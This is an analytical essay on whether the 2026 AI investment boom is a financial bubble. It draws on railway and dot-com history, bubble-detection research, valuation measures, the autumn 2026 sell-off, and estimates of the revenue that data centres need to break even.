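A few people controlled much of Britain's railway network in the 1840s, but the capital came from many small investors. George Hudson ran companies that owned more than a quarter of the country's track, while thousands of merchants, lawyers, clergymen and widows bought the shares. They typically paid a tenth or less of a share's face value up front and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, somewhat like SoftBank's instalments. Many of these calls fell due between 1846 and 1848, during a credit shortage. Subscribers sold shares to meet them, prices fell, and companies abandoned lines that Parliament had approved.

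Around 1900 American railways were a larger part of the stock market than AI is now. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, finance researchers who compile long-run records of share returns, put railways at 63% of the market's value in 1900. Much of the concentration within the industry followed a bust in the 1890s, when many lines went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. The stock exchange listed few industrial companies, so railways made up a larger share of the market than of the economy.

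Railways are now a tiny part of the American stock market, but Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares beat the market over the century or so after 1900. Railways' share of the market shrank largely because car makers, oil companies, banks and software firms listed their shares, so the decline did not mean that railway investors had lost money.

The usual example is technology shares in 2000, when concentration did come before a crash. The ten largest companies then made up only about 27% of the S&P 500, well below today's figure. That year stands out more for the price investors paid for each dollar of profit.

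### From concentration to a bubble

Written out in steps, the argument that concentration is a sign of a bubble goes roughly like this:

1. A few firms hold an unusually large share of the market's value.
2. That share is larger than their share of today's profits.
3. Their future profits will not grow enough to justify the difference.
4. So there is a price bubble in these firms' shares.

The first step is true. The second is true by a moderate margin, going by the J.P. Morgan figures, and was true by a very large margin in 2000. The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which is a forecast of AI income. Someone could make the same forecast about a market of 500 equally sized firms, so it isn't about concentration. The disagreement over the $200 share also came down to a forecast of AI income.

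Defenders of current prices reply that a few firms hold so much value because they sell things that are scarce and hard to copy. Nvidia designs the chips that most labs want, TSMC is the only company that can make the most advanced of them in quantity, and the hyperscalers own data centres and power connections that take years to replace. This scarcity produces very high profits, which can justify high share prices. It is a good explanation of present values but a weaker guide to those in 2030, because high profits attract competitors and because customers who are short of a product this year may have plenty the next.

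Slow depreciation also inflates those profits during a boom, because the suppliers record the whole sale at once while the buyer spreads the cost over years. If the suppliers keep half of Google's $33 billion as profit, the combined reported profits of Google and its suppliers rise by about $15 billion that quarter, even after Google's first $1.4 billion of depreciation and with no extra spending on AI by final customers. When the buyer and suppliers are all in the S&P 500, this raises the index's total earnings. The top ten's share of earnings is therefore weaker evidence against a bubble than it first appears.

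On whether concentrated markets do worse afterwards, Carlson cites Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley, who found that the S&P 500's returns were above average while concentration was rising and below average while it was falling. This is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because when the largest companies do well, they raise both the index and their own share of it. The finding does not help an investor predict when concentration will fall.

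In October 2024, strategists at Goldman Sachs used the level of concentration to forecast that the S&P 500 would return about 3% a year over the next decade, against about 7% if they ignored concentration. Returns were strong over the following two years, which counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, since eight years remain. Forecasting from concentration is difficult because American history has only a handful of concentration peaks, and the railways of 1900 and the technology shares of 2000 support opposite conclusions.

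Capitalbolsa's *Las grandes OPV tecnológicas no tienen por qué hundir la Bolsa* (2026) reports Deutsche Bank's view that the large technology listings of 2026 need not sink share prices, because companies usually sell a lot of shares when markets are doing well. Other research links heavy selling to euphoria and poor later returns. Both can be true, since companies prefer to sell when prices are high. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2000 that American shares tended to do badly after years in which companies raised an unusually large part of their funds by issuing shares. By that standard the 2026 listings are a warning, although a few giant listings may not be followed by the same poor returns as the broad waves of issuance in their data.

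Concentration makes any fall hurt more people. If the ten largest companies lose half their value and nothing else changes, an index in which they make up 40% drops by 20%. In 2015, when the ten largest made up 17%, the same loss would have lowered the index by about 8.5%.

### How long rich backers can wait

Debt payments are due on fixed dates. If a railway or a neocloud misses an interest payment, its lenders can take its assets, and construction stops even if its owners still believe in the project. A shareholder who puts in new money can wait for a return as long as the money lasts. Many internet start-ups in 2000 had neither profits nor patient owners, and they closed within months once investors stopped buying new shares.

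Some AI backers can wait a very long time for a profit. If a lab spends $20 billion a year more than it earns, a $20 billion fund can cover the gap for one year. Someone with $800 billion in shares could cover it by selling 2.5% of them each year, if the sales did not push the price down too far. Meta's division for virtual reality and smart glasses, for example, has lost more than $70 billion since 2020, and shareholders who objected could not close it because of Zuckerberg's votes. Since the xAI merger, SpaceX's satellite business can similarly help pay for the lab.

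Investors who can wait years for a return can be good for the economy. A useful technology may take ten years to become profitable, and a backer who can wait that long will not have to scrap it in year three. But the same patience keeps orders for chips and buildings coming after demand from paying customers has fallen behind supply, and each extra year of overbuilding ties up more electricians, transformers and land. An early default would have hurt the lender but cost everyone else less.

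The backers are also less able to keep funding the labs through a bust than their fortunes suggest, because so much of their wealth is in shares of AI companies. A fall in those shares would shrink their fortunes just when the labs need the money. SoftBank has borrowed to invest, and Ellison has pledged a large block of Oracle shares as security for personal loans.

Hudson's railways ran short of money when thousands of households, each for its own reasons, could not pay the next instalment on their shares. Today perhaps a dozen people make the comparable decisions, and most of them own stakes in one another's companies and watch the same share prices. Son alone decides whether SoftBank invests more in OpenAI, and Amazon's remaining $35 billion depends on conditions that Amazon helped to write.

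## Speculative enthusiasm and how it is measured

A dozen or so backers decide how long the labs keep getting new money, but millions of people set the price of AI shares, and some of them hardly care what the companies will earn. Speculation means buying an asset mainly to resell it at a higher price. It differs from optimism about income, though the two are easy to confuse. Two people might buy the $200 share that will pay $5 next year for different reasons. One expects that income to grow by 6% a year, values the share at $250 and would happily keep it indefinitely. The other values it at $125 but expects someone to pay $220 for it by the summer. The first buyer may be too optimistic, but only the second is speculating, because that plan depends on finding another buyer.

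Speculators and investors who think an asset is undervalued can place the same order with the same broker, so researchers can't tell them apart from trading records. Motives can also change as a price climbs. The finance professor Itay Goldstein told Penn Today that bubbles usually begin with people who think something is undervalued, and that later buyers start asking "How much higher can it go?" Researchers therefore look for conditions in which speculation tends to flourish, or for price patterns it tends to produce.

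### Two checklists

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 88 technologies from about 150 years. Unlike most histories of bubbles, theirs included technologies that never had one. They identified four factors that made the difference: uncertainty about how the technology will make money, companies whose fate depends wholly on it ("pure plays"), novice investors, and a persuasive story. American aviation had all four after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic alone in 1927, and its shares soared. The transistor mattered at least as much, but it came out of AT&T, a telephone monopoly, so in 1948 nobody could buy shares in a company that made only transistors.

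AI scores high on uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the labs, the cloud companies or their customers will keep most of the gains. Pure plays, companies whose value depends mainly on AI, were scarce at first. In 2023 investors betting on AI mostly had to buy Microsoft or Google, which would do fine without it. Since then data centres have grown to 92% of Nvidia's sales, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have listed their shares. Novice investors are plentiful, since phone apps let anyone buy a fraction of a share without commission, though many newcomers hold AI shares only through an index fund that they mean to keep until retirement. The story that AI will change every industry within ten years is easy to believe, because anyone can try a chatbot and nobody can prove the prediction wrong until the ten years are up.

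In *Boom and Bust* (2020), William Quinn and John Turner, financial historians at Queen's University Belfast, compare a bubble to a fire. Easily traded assets are the oxygen, cheap money and credit are the fuel, and speculation is the heat. A new technology or a government policy is the spark.

Shares in AI companies are very easy to trade, though shares in the labs became so only with the listings of 2026. Chips and half-built data centres are not easy to trade. Of the items on the list, cheap money fits worst. The American government was paying 4.84% a year on ten-year loans in early November 2026, so investors could earn a decent return without buying into AI. Credit fits better, because lenders have been eager to finance data centres even at these rates. The last item, speculation, is what an observer wants to detect, so ticking it needs separate evidence.

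AI therefore meets nearly every condition on both lists, which is some evidence of a bubble, but weaker evidence than it seems. Quinn and Turner mostly studied episodes that became bubbles, so their triangle can't show how often all the conditions held without a bubble following. Goldfarb and Kirsch do include cases without bubbles, but it is easier to score a story as persuasive once you know that people fell for it.

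### How often steep rises end in crashes

Counting past price run-ups avoids some of that hindsight. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tests Fama's claim that price falls are never predictable. The researchers searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had returned at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and in excess of the market, and at least 50% over five years. They found 40 cases, and defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the following two years. They then ran the same search on industry sectors in other countries from 1985 and found 107 cases.

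| Return over two years, outright and above the market | US industries that then crashed | Foreign sectors that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (all industries, all months) | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 50% |
| 150% or more | 80% | 67% |

A steep rise made a crash much more likely, but the average return afterwards was almost zero. The 21 American industries that crashed lost 42% over the next two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. Fama was therefore wrong to conclude that nothing was predictable, although he was right about average returns. Investors who bet against a boom could still lose money before the crash, because the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked.

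Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. In those that crashed, prices tended to be more volatile and to accelerate towards the end, companies sold more new shares, and young firms' shares outperformed those of older ones. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data, so Nvidia's revenue is weak evidence of safety. The record listings of 2026 are a bad sign, given the finding on new shares.

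Forty cases is a small sample, and many of them overlap. For instance, software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment appear as four separate booms in the late 1990s, although all four were part of the dot-com boom. The 80% in the bottom row comes from only 15 cases.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, roughly doubled in the two years to early November 2026, while the S&P 500 rose by about a third. That lead of about 60 percentage points, which was larger before a bad October, falls between two rows of the table. The historical odds of a crash would then be between a fifth and a half, which is well above normal but far from certainty.

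In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Sorescu and colleagues examined 51 major innovations that reached the market between 1825 and 2000. Using statistical tests, they found a rapid rise and subsequent fall in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The swings were larger for three kinds of innovation, and AI fits all three: those that were more radical, those that were more visible, and those that became more useful as other products grew up around them, as smartphones did with apps.

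The companies also raised more money in proportion to the size of the boom, and their shares still beat the market from the beginning of the bubble to the end. Both findings cover only innovations that turned out to be major. Investors at the time also put money into inventions that came to nothing, and the average leaves out those losses.

### Testing for explosive prices

Engsted's test on the American market looked at one long period and asked whether the ratio of prices to dividends grew explosively. Most researchers now use a version that Peter Phillips and colleagues developed, which hunts for short bursts of explosive growth inside a longer record. It works roughly like this:

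1. The researcher takes a record of a share price, usually in logarithms, and cuts out one stretch of it.
2. Within that stretch, the researcher estimates how strongly each price depends on the one before. A coefficient of 1 means that the price wanders without direction. A coefficient of 1.03 on monthly data means that a gap between the price and its starting level tends to widen by 3% a month, so that it doubles in about two years.
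3. The researcher divides the excess over 1 by its margin of error, repeats this for a great many stretches with different start and end dates, and keeps the highest score.
4. A computer generates thousands of wandering prices with no bubble in them and scores them in the same way. If the real price scores higher than 95% of these, the researcher rejects the idea that it merely wandered.
5. The dates at which the score rises above the threshold and drops back below it mark the start and end of the episode.

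In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied this test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. They found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the index and in every company except Apple.

Later work has weakened that finding. The simulated prices in step 4 usually have roughly constant volatility, whereas real AI shares have calm months and volatile ones, and a volatile month can look like an explosion. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) built a version of the test that allows for changing volatility and compared it with an older version on 12 AI-linked companies. The older version found bubbles in 11 of the 12 after 2022, and theirs found bubbles in six. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still running when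 their data ended in 2026. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. Their threshold was looser than usual. About one in ten prices without a bubble would cross it, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm.

A more basic problem is that value can explode too. To an investor who wants an 8% return, a payment of $108 due in ten years is worth about $50 today and $54 next year. A $50 bubble in a price would have to grow at the same rate. If investors expect a technology to pay off mostly in the 2030s, the value of that payoff rises every year as the date approaches, and a test that uses only prices can't distinguish that rise from a bubble.

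Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets without speculation in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth. The standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% to 100% of them, depending on the price measure used.

They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019, used that relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025, and tested only the gap between the actual and predicted index. The gap showed no explosive growth, with a score of −0.28 when even the loosest threshold was 1.81. For the dot-com boom, the same procedure found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, though the result was weak and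 disappeared with some other choices of estimation period.

This is decent evidence that the Nasdaq as a whole did not behave in 2020–2025 as it did in early 2000. It is much weaker evidence that prices were right, because the predicted index rises with the spending boom. Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% more investment in information technology raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 23%. If companies overbuild, the prediction rises too and shares look cheap, which may be partly why the actual index averaged about 17% below the prediction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that finding nothing limits how much explosive growth could remain but does not prove that speculation is absent.

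These tests don't predict when, or whether, a price will fall. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but two years later the company reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion. *Magnificent 7* uses a method from physics to look for prices that rise faster and faster, with increasingly frequent wobbles. It found this pattern in four of the seven companies and forecast a turn between February and June 2025. Shares did plunge in April 2025, but only after the American government announced new tariffs, and they recovered within months. The tests would also miss a price that jumped to an unreasonably high level and stayed there, since it wouldn't be accelerating.

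### Valuations, borrowing and surveys

The best-known gauge of valuation, popularised by Shiller, is the ratio of share prices to average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. Averaging over ten years stops one unusually good or bad year from distorting the ratio. The ratio for the S&P 500 has averaged about 17 since 1881. It peaked at 44 in December 1999 and stood at about 40 in the autumn of 2025. The autumn 2026 sell-off took the index back to roughly where it had started the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*). Average earnings had kept growing, so the ratio was probably in the middle or upper thirties, still about twice the long-run average.

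A high ratio has, on average, been followed by a decade of poor returns, but it has been useless for timing the market. The ratio also uses profits from before the boom as a guide to profits after it. It makes shares look more expensive than they are if AI has raised earnings permanently, and cheaper than they are if slow depreciation has inflated recent earnings.

Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, uses a blunter rule. The asset manager GMO, which Grantham co-founded, counts anything priced more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend as a bubble. By that rule, American shares had been in a bubble for a "prolonged period" by January 2026. Fama's side would expect a bad definition to produce bubbles that last for years, and Grantham accepts that a few of the more than 300 past cases were lasting changes, such as the rise in the price of oil after 1970.

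Borrowing gives a better idea of motive, because few people pay interest on a share they plan to hold for thirty years. Customers of American brokers owed $1.18 trillion against their shares in October 2025, according to the industry regulator FINRA, about 45% more than a year before. That growth is more striking than the level of debt, which was a little under 2% of the value of all American shares, about the same as in March 2000, when share prices peaked. Individuals accounted for roughly a fifth of American share trading in 2025. More than half of the trading in S&P 500 options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, was in options that expired the same day, which have very little to do with expectations of AI income in 2035.

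In October 2025, 54% of the fund managers who answered Bank of America's monthly survey said that AI shares were in a bubble. In November the managers held only 3.7% of their funds in cash, a low level, so some of them must have owned shares that they believed were overpriced. They may have hoped to sell in time or feared losing clients if they sat out a rising market. By May 2026, holding such shares was being openly recommended. According to Fortune's summary, Wells Fargo's view was that AI was a "euphoric" bubble and that investors should ride it until it popped, advice that closely matches the definition of speculation.

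### A boom and a fall with no mistake in it

Some economists think all this evidence is consistent with rational investors. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which share prices in a new industry soar and then drop, even though investors never knowingly overpay or ignore facts.

The first half of the mechanism is that uncertainty can make a share more valuable. Suppose investors want an 8% return on the share, which will pay a $5 dividend next year. If they were sure the dividend would grow 5% a year, they would pay $167. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 4% or 6%. The share would be worth $125 in the first case and $250 in the second, so a fair price today is $187.50. The average growth forecast is the same, but the good outcome adds more value than the bad one takes away. As encouraging news comes in, the price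 rises towards $250.

While a technology is small, its failure would hurt few people besides its shareholders. Investors can spread that risk by owning many other things, so they don't ask for much extra return. Once the whole economy begins to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hit wages, profits and other shares at the same time, so owning other things would no longer protect investors, and they want a higher return for holding the share. If the required return rises from 8% to 9% while expected growth stays at 5.5%, the share's value drops from $200 to $143, a fall of nearly 30% without any bad news about the technology.

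Nobody could have profited from predicting this fall, because investors did not know at the start whether the technology would be good enough for the whole economy to adopt. Historians see the boom and fall afterwards because they study railways and the internet, not inventions that failed to spread. Pástor and Veronesi found that American railway shares in 1830–1861 and internet shares in 1992–2005 fitted the model.

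AI in 2026 fits the model well. AI-related companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500, so an ordinary saver can't diversify away from them, and this is the change in risk that the model requires. The model is also consistent with the finding of Sorescu and colleagues that innovators' shares beat the market despite the bubble. It is harder to reconcile with the finding of Greenwood and colleagues that heavy share sales help to predict a fall, because in the model the fall is unpredictable. A defender could answer that companies sensibly sell shares when investors accept low returns, and low returns then follow. But this explains mild disappointments more easily than losses of 40%.

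Even if prices are fair in the model's sense, someone who buys at the top still loses money, and a company that builds data centres on a rational but mistaken forecast still ends up with too many.

### The fall in the autumn of 2026

Nvidia reached its $5.7 trillion record around the start of October, and the Nasdaq Composite also set a record that month, though chip shares weakened. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and voters in several places backed limits on new data centres. Shares rallied the next day, then fell hard on 5 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives that day's closing figures. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) covers a second plunge on 20 November, and EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* covers a smaller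 fall on 4 December.

| 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | −9.3% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | −14% |
| 4 December (during trading) | n/a | nearly −2% | −7.4% |

Shares fell further in companies closer to the building work. On 5 November the chip designer AMD fell 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell 2% to 4%. By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen for seven days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2020. Chip shares as a group lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to the news site 24/7 Wall St. Markets then recovered a little, and the Nasdaq ended 4 December at 24,187, about 12% below its October record.

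The fall in chip shares is not yet a crash by the 40% standard that Greenwood and colleagues used. In 17 of their 21 American crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. Chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, but by less than 20% each time.

Politics was the most common explanation for the fall in tech stocks on 5 November. The analyst Dan Ives, who is usually bullish, expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering the biggest selloff since Covid*). He thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American AI data centres would never go ahead. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*).

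The pattern of losses fits this explanation quite well. Limits on new building would hurt the companies that sell equipment, but would cushion the hyperscalers by making existing data centres scarcer. The timing fits less well, because investors knew the election results on 4 November, when the market as a whole rose. But CoreWeave fell that day, so some investors may have worked out the consequences sooner than others.

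Others blamed the cost of borrowing. Reuters reported that the price of five-year insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record, which suggests that lenders as well as shareholders were getting nervous. A general rise in interest rates can't have been the cause on 5 November, because the yield on ten-year government bonds fell that day from 4.90% to 4.84%. News about the wider economy was also good, so investors' fears were specific to AI, or at least to the companies building for it.

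A rise in the required return, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model, would also make prices fall on a day without bad economic news, and so would speculators rushing to sell first. Each of the three explanations implies a different outcome. If politics was the cause, companies will cancel projects and chip orders will fall short of the old forecasts. If investors now want a higher return for the same income, the forecasts will still be met and people who bought after the fall should do well. If prices had depended on speculators expecting to resell, they could keep falling even if forecasts did not change, because the buyers those speculators were counting on would be gone.

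By 20 November, the reported worry had shifted to whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for what they were building, and the same worry was reported on 4 December. Enough sales and spending figures now exist to begin answering that question.

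## Spending compared with revenue

Overbuilding is easier to check for than a price bubble because an analyst can compare spending with revenue without judging investors' beliefs. A lasting gap between the two is the most direct sign of overbuilding.

The gap is also easy to misread, since every new industry spends before it earns. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, cites the tech writer Ed Zitron's estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Google would have invested about $560 billion in AI over two years and earned $35 billion from it, a ratio of 16 to one. A new power station would look as bad in its first month, having cost billions and sold a few weeks of electricity. A more useful measure is how much revenue the assets must bring in during each year that they work.

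### What $100 billion has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, with $68 billion for equipment and $32 billion for buildings and power connections, the same split as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Suppose also that the equipment lasts six years, investors want a 10% return, and half of revenue goes on running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff. Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same three assumptions, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). Finally, suppose the buildings and power connections last 20 years.

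Dividing $68 billion by six gives $11.3 billion a year, but that only returns the investors' money. They also want 10% a year on whatever they have not yet got back, as a bank does with a mortgage. The level yearly payment that covers both is

payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the required return and n is the asset's life in years. At 10%, this comes to 23 cents per dollar of cost for a six-year life, 40 cents for three years and 12 cents for 20 years.

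| Yearly amounts | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for equipment ($68bn) | $15.6bn | $27.3bn |
| Payment for buildings and power ($32bn) | $3.8bn | $3.8bn |
| Running costs (half of revenue) | $19.4bn | $31.1bn |
| **Revenue needed to break even** | **about $39bn** | **about $62bn** |

The lifespan of the chips matters more than the return investors ask for. With a six-year lifespan, cutting the return from 10% to 5% lowers the answer only to $32 billion. Analysts disagree about which lifespan to assume. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* argues for about three years, on the grounds that an older chip still covers its running costs but no longer earns a return.

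The three-year column probably overstates how much the company needs, because it raises running costs by $12 billion, and replacing chips sooner doesn't use more electricity. If running costs stayed at $19.4 billion, the company would need about $50 billion a year. The example also understates what the equipment must earn at first, because it assumes that customers pay the same every year. If the equipment's earnings fall by 20% a year as newer chips arrive, it must bring in $24 billion in its first year, instead of $15.6 billion, to pay for itself over six years.

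These figures cover only one year's building. A company that spends $100 billion every year needs $39 billion of revenue to support purchases from the first year, $77 billion to support those from the first two years, and $232 billion to support those from the first six.

### Estimates for the whole industry

Van Nieuwerburgh's October estimate covers nearly $9 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032. Once all of it is running normally, that investment needs $3.55 trillion of revenue a year, or $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years. Scaling the $100 billion example up to $9 trillion gives almost the same answers, so the example's weakness in how it treats running costs probably applies to the $5.7 trillion figure too. About $4.6 trillion would be fairer.

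Pringle (2026), in *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*, reports the investment firm Apollo's estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $7 billion a year to own and run. Apollo thinks the final customers must pay nearly three times that, $20 billion, because the cloud company, the lab and the seller of the finished application each need a profit. Pringle also reports a much lower figure from Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's.

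The consultancy Bain has raised its estimate the most. Its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the revenue needed in 2030 at $2 trillion. A year later, Bain's figure for 2031 was $6 trillion, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026).

Two investors have published smaller figures for a single round of spending. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes Harris Kupperman, who doubled his estimate within months because he decided that data centres go out of date faster than he had first assumed. The venture capitalist Tunguz used a version of the calculation above, assuming a five-year life, 5% interest and a 60% margin.

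| Who estimated it | When | Yearly revenue needed | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupperman, in Transformer | 2025 | $160bn, later $320bn or more | Data centres built in 2025 |
| Tunguz | 2026 | $180bn | $431bn of spending |
| Zandi, in Pringle | November 2026 | nearly $780bn by 2030 | AI's costs and investors' returns |
| Apollo, in Pringle | November 2026 | $1.5–2tn by the end of 2028 | About 100 gigawatts |
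| Bain | September 2025 | $2tn by 2030 | Expected world demand for computing |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes | October 2026 | $3.55tn when mature | 188 gigawatts in the United States |
| Bain, in The National | September 2026 | $6tn by 2031 | World spending of up to $1.5tn a year |

The totals differ enormously, but some of the estimates nearly agree on what a data centre has to earn. For each $100 billion invested, Van Nieuwerburgh's figures come to about $39 billion a year and Tunguz's to $42 billion. Apollo's come to about $49 billion, using Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much companies will build.

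Zandi's figure looks low by this standard. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists capital spending by the five American hyperscalers of $381 billion in 2025, a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. If each $100 billion of spending requires $39 billion of annual revenue, those three years alone require about $860 billion a year. Zandi may be leaving out spending that has little to do with AI. Even with the lower figure, Zandi expects AI to fall short, with $660 billion of revenue in 2030 and a return of about 4%, roughly what investors could get from government bonds.

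Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers know what they are doing, and work out what would have to be true for the spending to pay off. They find that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive, which by itself would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. This method is useful for finding out what the builders are betting on, but it can't detect overbuilding, because it treats every extra data centre as evidence that somebody expects more demand.

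### What AI earns now

Anthropic's accounts are the best source on an AI lab's sales, because it had to publish them to list its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the filing of 2 November. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

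Operating expenses rose faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, which turned a profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing rented on short contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. The expenses also included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic's margin fell from 19% to 15%.

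The same filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, most of them for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) covers a later version, in which the total is $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. The total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion of computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

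From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year. Its run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, calculated by scaling up the last 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments only if it keeps growing, though it can grow more slowly than it has been. A lab whose sales levelled off would be in serious trouble.

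No reliable total exists for the industry's AI revenue, partly because cloud companies mix AI with their other sales. In Apollo's note, Robert Bittencourt writes that AI revenue would have to grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 each year for two years to reach $1.5–2 trillion, which implies about $290 billion a year now. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $75.2 billion in a single quarter, or about $300 billion a year, so one supplier takes in roughly as much as all the final customers pay.

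The break-even rate gives weaker evidence of overbuilding. If everything the five hyperscalers bought in 2025 and half of what they bought in 2026 is now in use, those assets need to earn about $290 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years, and about $470 billion if it lasts three. Current revenue is about equal to the lower figure. The comparison is rough, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and the same revenue also has to support neoclouds and Chinese data centres. Still, it suggests that the industry has not wildly overbuilt for existing demand. The risk comes from the orders placed since, because the required revenue triples once the 2027 purchases are running.

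For years the hyperscalers could cover any shortfall from their older businesses. They now have less room to do so. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time.

### Railways and telecoms

In 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson compared the gap between AI spending and revenue with the gaps in earlier booms. Data-centre spending was about $400 billion a year and AI revenue was perhaps $60 billion, a ratio of between six and seven to one. The ratio was about four to one in the telecoms boom and two to one in the railway boom. On the Apollo figure, the ratio for AI has since fallen to a little under three to one, although the two revenue figures may not cover the same things.

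These ratios depend heavily on whose revenue is counted. American telecoms companies took in nearly $300 billion in 2000 and spent about $120 billion on capital, or 40 cents for each dollar of revenue. A ratio of four to one must leave out most telephone revenue. By the same broad measure, the five hyperscalers spent about 22 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. Their spending roughly doubled in 2026 while sales grew far more slowly, so that year's figure will probably be close to that of the telecoms companies at their peak.

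The ratio of railway spending to revenue depends on which boom is measured. British railway companies spent roughly £44 million on construction in 1847 and took in about £9 million, a ratio closer to five to one than two to one.

Even a perfectly measured ratio of spending to revenue would make AI look stronger than it is compared with railways, because track lasts much longer than chips. Assuming a 10% return and the same running costs for both, $100 billion of railway spread over 40 years needs about $20 billion of revenue a year, while $100 billion of data centres with six-year equipment needs about $40 billion. At the same two-to-one ratio, an AI boom is in a worse position than a railway boom unless its revenue grows faster, which so far it has.

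The telecoms boom offers a better lesson about forecasting than about ratios of spending to revenue. Builders in the late 1990s believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, quoted in Transformer, saw at the time that it was only doubling each year. After two years, a network built for tenfold annual growth could carry 100 times the original traffic, but traffic had only quadrupled. Builders of AI data centres have much better information, because the labs and cloud companies measure use directly. But their orders for 2028 still rest on forecasts, and a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in expected demand within two or three years.

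### Money that comes back

Circular financing makes revenue harder to interpret. By mid-2026, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, a deal InterCapital lists among Anthropic's computing contracts.

Suppose Anthropic spends $5 billion of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud. The funding round looks like evidence that investors want to own AI labs, and the cloud sales look like evidence that customers want computing. Citing both counts the same $5 billion as demand twice, though nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. Amazon has its cash back and owns some Anthropic shares, in exchange for $5 billion worth of computing.

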